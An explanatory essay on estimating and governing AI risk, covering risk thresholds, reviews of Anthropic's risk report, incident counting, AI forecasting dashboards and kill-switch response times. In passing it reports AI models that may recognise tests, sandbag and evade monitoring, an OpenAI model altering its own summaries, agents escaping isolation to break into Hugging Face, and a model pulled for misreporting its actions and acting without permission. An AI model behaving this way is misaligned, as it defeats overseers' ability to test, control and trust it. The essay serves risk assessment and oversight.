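Aviation has the best-known limit. Under the US rule that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung quote in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators started with a target of one serious accident due to system failures per 10 million flight-hours, then divided it by the number of types of failure that could cause one, which they assumed to be about 100 per aircraft.

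The same number per message would be far less strict, because it would allow the example assistant one catastrophic failure every two days.

The UK nuclear regulator uses two limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

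Many regulators limit each individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. This is lenient for a product with many users, since 50 million users at that limit would mean 50 expected deaths a year. The limit also doesn't distinguish between 50 separate deaths every year and a single fault that kills all 50 million users once in a million years.

Regulators therefore set further limits for events that kill many people at once, and these vary far more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from once in a million years, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to once in 100 billion years, under Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. The range shows how much these limits depend on judgement and custom. Koessler and colleagues, who take these figures from an earlier survey, report that most regulators seem to have copied limits from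 other industries or countries, and that few seem to have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

It also matters how many scenarios one limit covers. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the earlier total of 90. Without an overall limit, a developer could divide harm B into ten scenarios and pass a 1% limit on each, even if the combined chance was nearly 10%.

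All these limits are far below the Delphi experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI worldwide, which were often above 10% over five years. But a strict limit is useful only if somebody can check whether it is met. An aircraft manufacturer can test parts separately and draw on decades of flight records, whereas an AI developer has little comparable evidence.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

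Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For harm B, this could work as follows:

1. Set the risk threshold at a 1% yearly chance of an attack above $1 billion.
2. Use a risk model to find what would breach it. At an index of 1.05, the limit allows 14 successful attacks a year, or a success rate of 1.4% over 1,000 attempts.
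3. Find the level of ability that leads to that rate. Suppose experts expect a success rate of 1% without AI, 1.4% with an AI that solves half the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and 2% with one that solves four fifths.
4. Set the capability threshold at half the tasks. A model that scores higher needs safeguards that bring the success rate back to 1.4%.

The developer can then base its everyday decisions on a score it can measure, and use the risk model to justify the threshold it chose for that score. But every error in the model carries over to the threshold. If criminals doubled their attempts to 2,000, the same threshold would allow 28 successful attacks, and the developer would have to lower it.

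One argument for starting from risk is that it measures different dangers in the same unit. Capability thresholds for hacking and for biology might look equally strict but allow very different amounts of harm. A risk limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever estimate it got is acceptable. And a regulator that limits risk doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

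The main argument against setting a risk limit is that the estimates are very unreliable. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and for harm B a company could do that just by choosing 1.2 over 1.05. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily manipulate the total. They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. That seems right for estimates as uncertain as those for harm B, although a limit with no fixed consequence is easier to ignore.

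The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, similarly combines the two kinds of threshold. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They must also define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to those tiers. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code doesn't set an acceptable probability, so each developer chooses the limit as well as estimating the risk.

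Anthropic has moved away from binding limits. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. The policy relies more on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that it was necessary for flexibility.

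The company still uses capability thresholds, and one covers AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes this threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help.

### Judging a developer's estimate

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". The rating in February was "very low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised it after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

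Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, including these three:

- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists anyway, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Words like these cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three claims to fail. One reader might give the failures chances of 10%, 2% and 30%, which multiply to 0.06%. Another might choose 25%, 5% and 45%, which multiply to 0.56%, about nine times as much. Only the first estimate is below a limit of 0.1%.

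Multiplying also assumes that the claims fail independently, but a model that recognises when it is being tested could make all three wrong at once. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. Such a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, behave well in alignment tests and, if it understood the monitoring, avoid getting caught. If there were a 1% chance of such a model, and it caused a catastrophe half the time, that alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the estimated probability of catastrophe.

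In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the section's conclusion but not with the argument for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

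Their most serious criticism was that they weren't confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A "low" rating is informative only if the methods would probably have given a different rating had the risk been high. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods give "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give "low" 70% of the time when the risk is high, the rating reduces the reader's estimate only to 7.6%. If they give "low" 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate falls to 1.2%.

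How long a low risk rating stays valid also depends on why it is low. If it is low because current models have limited abilities, it may be wrong for their successors. A rating that depended on proven safeguards could remain valid for longer.

The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

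In November, METR assessed another part of the same report with much more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic held that they had not, though it was less sure than before. A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk threshold, but people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it if they can't agree on how to measure the capability. In a May 2026 review, METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this kind of risk.

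Engineers would also object to relying so heavily on tests of finished models. In other industries, developers often present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases for mostly arguing that a model is safe because nobody found a problem before release. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of design decisions throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. On this view, an assessor should also examine how the developer trained the model and controlled access to it. Anthropic's report contains some evidence of this kind. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists lapses that the report covers, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

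### When the worst case has no limit

If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero makes the expected harm infinite, whether that chance is one in a trillion or 10%. A developer also can't use expected harm to choose between releasing a model and withholding it, because withholding it has some tiny chance of ending in extinction too, for example if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic.

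The economist Martin Weitzman found a less obvious version of this problem in 2009, in work on climate change. His dismal theorem concerns how much people should give up today for one extra dollar of consumption that is guaranteed in the future. An extra dollar is worth more to someone poor. In a common formula, it is worth 100 times as much to someone ten times poorer. Suppose that the chances of disaster are as follows:

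| People become poorer by a factor of | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |

Each rarer disaster adds ten times as much to the total as the one before, so the total grows without limit. A cap on losses helped with harm B but doesn't help here, because nobody loses more than everything they have already. The total is infinite because people's last dollars are so valuable.

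Weitzman showed that ordinary uncertainty can produce such a tail. Even if future growth follows a bell curve, people have to estimate the curve's spread from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes much more likely than under the bell curve itself, and in his model their probability falls even more slowly than in the table. The same effect raised the estimate for harm B when the tail index was uncertain.

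William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only with a very heavy tail and a formula in which a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as though that formula were true, since they accept small risks of death to save time or money. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange added in 2014 that an infinite value for the first guaranteed dollar doesn't mean people should give up everything. Once some wealth is certain to survive the disaster, the next dollar has a finite value because nobody can fall to zero.

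Other critics reject the probabilities themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no similar past events to count and no theory from which to calculate the chance, and a forecaster's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on such rare events. This is a strong objection to using any particular number, but a developer must still decide whether to release a model, and if it does, it is treating the risk as small enough whether or not it writes down a figure.

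There are three common ways to decide anyway. One is to put a finite value on the worst case. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A yearly chance of one in a billion would add $80 million to the assistant's expected harm, and one in a million would add $80 billion, about 500 times the total for harms A, B and C. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Counting future generations as well could make the loss many times larger. Weitzman accepted that a bound on the value of survival makes his result finite, but warned that the result is then very sensitive to the bound.

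Another way is to limit the probability of the scenario, for instance to one in a million per year, without putting a value on the loss. This works even if the loss is infinite, and it stops one guess from overwhelming the estimates for ordinary harms. It needs only a rough estimate of the probability. If careful estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the assistant would far exceed a one-in-a-million limit at either end of that range.

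The third way is precaution, which in its strictest form means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that this can rule out every option, including doing nothing, because each has some terrible possible outcome. Precaution makes more sense when one option could cause irreversible disaster and the alternative means giving up little. It is often a reasonable basis for delaying a release by three months to run more tests, but not for never releasing any AI system.

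For the example assistant, a reasonable combination would be to compare the expected harm of A, B and C with the benefits, put exceedance limits on the largest losses, and set a separate limit for any path to extinction.

### Benefits and who bears the risk

Suppose the assistant is worth $50 a year to each user. The total benefit is $2.5 billion a year, about 15 times the expected harm. If harm B had an index of 1.05, the benefit would still be five times the expected harm. On a simple comparison of totals, the developer should release the assistant.

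The people who bear the risk may disagree. Harm B makes up about three quarters of the expected harm, and its victims are companies and their customers, many of whom have never used the assistant. The benefits could pay for their losses several times over, but that helps them only if somebody compensates them. To claim against the developer, they would first need to prove that the criminals had used its assistant.

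Koessler and colleagues discuss consent as one criterion for acceptable risk. A user who accepts the risk of bad advice in return for a useful service has consented to something, though probably without knowing the odds, while someone whose records are stolen by criminals has not.

An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. In the earlier example of vulnerable users, the average chance of harm was 2 in a million a year, but 1% of users faced a chance of 1 in 10,000. The assistant would meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the average user, but it would not meet the same limit for every user, because 500,000 people face a higher risk than that. US rules for oil and gas facilities deal with this by setting stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

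Benefits are often harder to estimate than harms. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to measure aviation's social benefit, calculated how much benefit it provides for each death it risks, and applied the same ratio to ships. AI companies' revenue would leave out much of AI's benefit, such as scientific advances that other people use for free.

The cost of safeguards matters as well. Suppose a filter would halve the attacks in harm B, which would bring the averaged chance of a $1 billion attack just below 1%. At an index of 1.2, it would prevent $60 million of expected harm a year. If it cost $100 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test. ALARP would probably still require it, because a cost of 1.7 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. At an index of 1.05, the filter would prevent $210 million of expected harm a year and pass both tests.

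Users bear part of the burden of safeguards when a filter blocks harmless requests. Amodei writes that Anthropic's biological safeguards miss very little but raise many false alarms, which frustrate legitimate biologists. Delaying a release also helps some people and hurts others. According to Amodei, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyber defence, and many companies secured their systems before similarly capable models became widely available. Most customers had to wait, and Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up much of its lead.

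Developers now usually make these trade-offs themselves, although they receive the revenue and other people suffer much of the harm. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, Anthropic's report also has a section on the benefits of the company's own work at the frontier, so the same company is assessing both the risks and the benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits. Regulators would still depend on developers for information about what the models can do and how people use them. Developers, however, lack what intelligence agencies know about who might attack and where society is most vulnerable.

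## Tracking the estimate after release

Once the example assistant is in use, the developer can start replacing estimates with counts. This works faster the more often the harm happens. Suppose the harm happens 10 times on average in some period, and an alarm goes off if the count reaches 16. The alarm will go off 84% of the time if the underlying rate doubles and 5% of the time if it stays the same. Noticing a doubling therefore takes roughly as long as it normally takes for ten events to happen.

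| Event | Normal rate | Time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (harm A) | 500 a day | half an hour |
| Financial loss from that advice | 5 a day | 2 days |
| Successful cyberattack (harm B) | 20 a year | 6 months |
| Attack that costs more than $1 billion | once in 200 years | 2,000 years |

The first row assumes that software finds every harmful message and flags nothing else. If it also flagged one harmless message in 100,000, it would flag 5,500 messages on a normal day and 6,000 after the number of harmful messages doubled. The doubling would still be clear within a day, because chance alone would rarely move the daily total by more than 150. But a 10% rise in false alarms would also add 500 flags, so somebody has to read a sample of the flagged messages to tell the two apart. The second and third rows are optimistic too, since most victims never tell the developer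 about their losses.

Waiting is impractical for the last row, because by the rule of three it would take 600 years without a $1 billion attack to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 0.5%. Shorter periods without an attack change the estimate very little. With the three tail indices used earlier (1.2, 1.05 and 0.9, all equally likely), the estimated yearly chance of such an attack was 1.9%. Ten years without one would lower it only to 1.7%. One attack in the first year would raise it to 3.0%.

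Smaller losses are more useful because, as Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*, people can observe them and may learn something about larger risks from them. Over five years, harm B would produce about 6 attacks above $10 million if the tail index is 1.2, and about 13 if it is 0.9. Counting these attacks helps only if the same process produces both small and large losses.

### Precursors

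For the rarest harms, the developer has to track events that occur more often and earlier in the chain leading to harm. Growth in use is the easiest to track, and 20% more messages means 20% more of harm A even if the model stays the same. For harm B, attempts are 50 times as common as successes. If the developer detects a tenth of the 1,000 attempts a year, it could notice a doubling in about five weeks, compared with six months if it counted only successes. The model's rate of misbehaviour and the permissions that users grant it can both change overnight, long before anyone gets hurt.

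Near misses matter most for harm C, the faulty update. Suppose the developer checks each update when it has reached only 1% of users, and catches two serious faults a year this way. For the yearly chance of harm C to be 1 in 1,000, the check could miss only about one serious fault in 2,000. If the near misses rise to six a year and the check is no better, the chance of harm C triples.

Near misses show how often faults arise, but they are poor evidence of how often the check fails to catch them. The developer can test this by planting faults, but the check would have to catch all of 6,000 planted faults to show a miss rate below one in 2,000. Near misses can also fall either because updates have become safer or because people have stopped looking.

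### A record that someone keeps

Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in risk modelling depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update the models. The minimum is a record with one row for each factor. For the example assistant, part of it could look like this:

| Factor | Estimate (range) | Source and date | Re-estimate when | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice per million messages | 1 (0.8 to 1.2) | replay of money conversations, October | a day has more than 570 cases, or a new model launches | head of evaluation |
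| Messages a day | 500 million | server logs, today | use grows by 20% | head of operations |
| Criminal groups | 200 (100 to 400) | expert panel, June | detected misuse rises by half in a quarter | head of threat intelligence |
| Success per attempt | 2% (1% to 7%) | expert panel, June | a model solves harder hacking tasks | head of threat intelligence |
| Tail index of attack losses | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.2) | insurance claims up to 2024 | an attack costs more than $100 million | risk analyst |
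| Yearly chance of harm C | 1 in 1,000 (no reliable range) | judgement, July | a serious fault reaches 1% of users | release manager |
| Actions without approval | none | permission list, today | the assistant gets any new tool | head of security |

The dates show that the tail index, the factor that matters most for large losses here, rests on the oldest data. The ranges show where new evidence would help most. Each row needs one named person to watch it, because otherwise several teams may each assume that another is doing so.

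The triggers should be fixed in advance, or people will be tempted to explain away an awkward number. They should also leave room for normal variation. The daily count of harmful messages would exceed 570 by chance about once every three years, but a developer with thirty daily triggers like this would get about ten false alarms a year.

Someone outside the company should also be able to see the record. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. They would assess the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear rules for escalating a problem. Continuous assessment would suit this record better than a single review before release, since most of the triggers concern changes after release.

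### Why incident counts mislead

In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. In one, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, and the company found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. How alarming that count is depends on the number of tasks, since 27 instances would be a lot in a thousand tasks but very few in a hundred million. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the cases as a measure of how often misalignment occurs.

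Getting from reports to a rate takes four more numbers:

rate = incidents reported ÷ (tasks × share monitored × share of incidents detected × share reported)

Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents from 10 million agent tasks. It monitors half of the tasks, detects 60% of the incidents in those, and reports half of the incidents it detects. Its reports therefore cover the equivalent of 1.5 million tasks (10 million × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), so the estimated rate is 20 incidents per million tasks. Dividing the reported incidents by all 10 million tasks would give 3 per million.

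The shares also change over time. Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask for its publication. The company has also extended its monitoring to more kinds of work. Both changes are improvements, but they will probably raise the number of published incidents even if the models behave no worse.

Delayed reporting causes the opposite error, so the most recent months in any incident database tend to look safer than they were. One of the six cases dated from October 2025, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

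A developer with two ways of finding incidents can estimate how many it misses. Suppose monitoring software finds 60 incidents, users report 20, and 12 are on both lists. The software found 12 of the users' 20, or 60%, so its 60 incidents suggest a total of about 100. This assumes the two methods work independently. If both mostly notice the obvious cases, the true total is higher.

### Scoring the forecasts

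The old values in the record are worth keeping because they let the developer check its forecasts. For a rate, such as harmful messages per million, the simplest score is the factor by which the forecast was wrong, which OpenAI uses for its replays. For ranges, the developer can check how often they contain the result. If a developer gave twenty 90% ranges and only 13 contained the outcome, its ranges are almost certainly too narrow.

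For a yes-or-no event, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If harm B averages 20 attacks a year, the chance of more than 25 in a year is 11%. That forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.79 if it does. An average over a hundred such questions is much better evidence of the forecaster's accuracy than a single score.

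Scoring does not work for the rarest events. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack at 0.5% and another puts it at 2%. If 2% is right, it would take about 230 years on average for the record to favour that estimate by 20 to 1. The only available substitute is good scores on common events, which requires assuming that skill at forecasting those events carries over to rare ones.

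A forecast can also be wrong because of what companies choose to publish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters were wrong about Cybench, the hacking benchmark that Murray and colleagues use, partly because they expected AI companies to be more reluctant to report high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 81%.

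### Letting AI models forecast catastrophe every week

The Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, is a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it on September 11. It works as follows:

1. The institute takes the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with no more than one model per family. The first group had two models from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5).
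2. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains.
3. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their unweighted median.
4. The models repeat the exercise every week.

The institute also runs a panel of human experts, which answered similar questions in May and June 2026.

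| Event | AIRO, September 10 | Median human expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

The gap between 0.3% and 0.47% is too small to mean much, because the two estimates differ in definition and timing. AIRO's definition is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's threshold was the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. A disaster that killed people slowly over ten years could meet the first definition and miss the second. But the panel's definition, read literally, also counts the nearly 4% of people who die of ordinary causes in any five years, so a smaller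 disaster would meet it. The panel also answered before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

The disagreement within each group is larger. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The experts' median for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

When Harford read the dashboard in October, the figure for 2050 had fallen below 5%. A change like that may reflect news or come from the method. The median of four answers is the midpoint between the middle two. If the models answer 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, the median is 6.0%. If a newer model replaces the third and answers 3%, the median drops to 4.0%, even though the other three answers are the same. Separating the two effects would require running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks.

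The case for trusting the models is their record on ForecastBench, which tests forecasts on questions that are later resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. However, the human forecasts in this comparison were last collected in 2024, and ForecastBench contains no global catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their objection to estimates of AI existential risk in a repost of their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, although Narayanan advises the institute's human panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

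Agreement among models is weak support for an estimate, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models how likely extinction or a similar loss of human power is. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts.

AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. If the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 is at the 75th percentile of the models' forecast, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times the usual figure. Such forecasts would be very useful because they link a measurable precursor to a rare harm, but they are probably AIRO's least reliable output. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions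 than on ordinary ones.

For a single deployment, AIRO works best as a trigger for review. Its 0.47% covers AI worldwide, so a developer can't put that figure into its own estimate. But if the forecast doubles, someone should check the models' rationales for anything missing from the record. The human panel's forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. Its median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid.

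### Safeguards that grow with a model's reach

A tracking record is useful only if somebody acts on it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes rules that would make the response automatic, modelled on the way banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. The proposal covers models that AI companies use internally. Its main measure is effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

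C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

In Mehta's example, a research agent has C = 3 × 10^26 operations, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15, so its ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. The company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper values, which raise the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10^25. This puts the agent in the strictest tier, which covers anything above 5 × 10^25. A company that discloses more can narrow the ranges and may face lighter rules.

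Falling short on either of two further measures can tighten the rules. The first is how consistently the model behaves under pressure, and the second is the number of hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. The agent has had 1,680 hours of testing, but they count as only 588 because the company's own staff did most of them. The agent falls short on both measures, so the company must restrict its network access, stop it from writing to production software and pay for an independent evaluation.

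The great merit of the formula is that it responds before any harm occurs. If the example assistant gained the ability to act on its own and its autonomy score rose from 0.1 to 0.5, its ECAR would be five times as high that day. But some of the assumptions look doubtful:

- Reach is relative to the industry leader. If a rival doubled the widest reach in the industry, the agent's R would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and its ECAR to 3.2 × 10^25. It would leave the strictest tier although nothing about it had changed. A count of the systems it can affect would avoid this.
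- A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so its ECAR is close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for R. With a minimum of 0.02, even a fully autonomous model of this size would score only 6 × 10^24, about an eighth of the boundary. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they reached Hugging Face, so the reach after an escape needs a separate estimate.
- Hours of testing are a weak measure of what testers would find. At the example's weights, a company could meet the 1,000-hour minimum with 3,334 hours by its own staff and no outsiders at all. Mehta wants to discount repeated tests, which would help.

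ECAR also omits probability and severity, so nobody can compare it with a limit such as a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. Mehta says the thresholds are illustrative and that companies would have a direct incentive to game the measures. In response, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits. The formula seems promising as a rule for when to investigate further, but it leaves out too much to serve as an estimate of risk.

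### Reviews before wider access

OpenAI already ties safeguards to how widely a model is available, in a simpler way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. As access widens, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

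The stages differ greatly in exposure. In internal use, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An estimate from the research stage is therefore a poor guide to the risk of internal use, and the review is a natural time to redo it.

A review is informative only if it sometimes rejects a model. OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that its review can do so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites a Wall Street Journal report quoting the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI still writes the standard, runs the tests and makes the decision.

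### How response time limits exposure

When a review misses a fault, the damage depends on how long the model keeps running:

messages affected = messages per hour × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

The example assistant handles about 21 million messages an hour. OpenAI has made the last step very short for its research systems. Every research job that uses a model has an identity number, and the software that produces the model's output checks with a central service, Control Room, whether that job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

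The earlier steps take much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's targets. An alert should follow within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and if staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. These targets apply to research and some internal use, and OpenAI has separate systems for taking down public models. If the same times applied to the example assistant, and a faulty update made one reply in 10,000 harmful, the result would be:

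| Step | Time | Messages | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | 30 minutes | 10.4 million | 1,042 |
| Rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 10.4 million | 1,042 |
| Stop the model | 35 seconds | 0.2 million | 20 |
| **Total** | **about an hour** | **21 million** | **2,104** |

Cutting the last step to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would prevent 1% of the harmful replies, while cutting the decision from 30 minutes to 10 would prevent a third. The table leaves out the time before anyone or anything notices a problem, which was about two days for the over-agreeable GPT-4o.

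The developer could skip the decision and stop the model at every alert. If there were 20 false alarms a year and each caused an hour's outage, the assistant would fail to answer about 417 million messages, or 0.2% of the year's total. That loss may be acceptable, but an outage also harms people who depend on the service. Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down, which is sensible for research. In a public product, the same design would turn one fault into an outage for all 50 million users. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job. Anyone weighing this trade-off would need both numbers.

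A fast halt helps most when harm builds up steadily, as with bad advice. It does little to reduce harm B, because criminals keep the code and plans the assistant has already given them. For harm C, its benefit depends on the fault. If agents with access to users' files all started deleting them at the same time, most of the damage could happen before the first alert.
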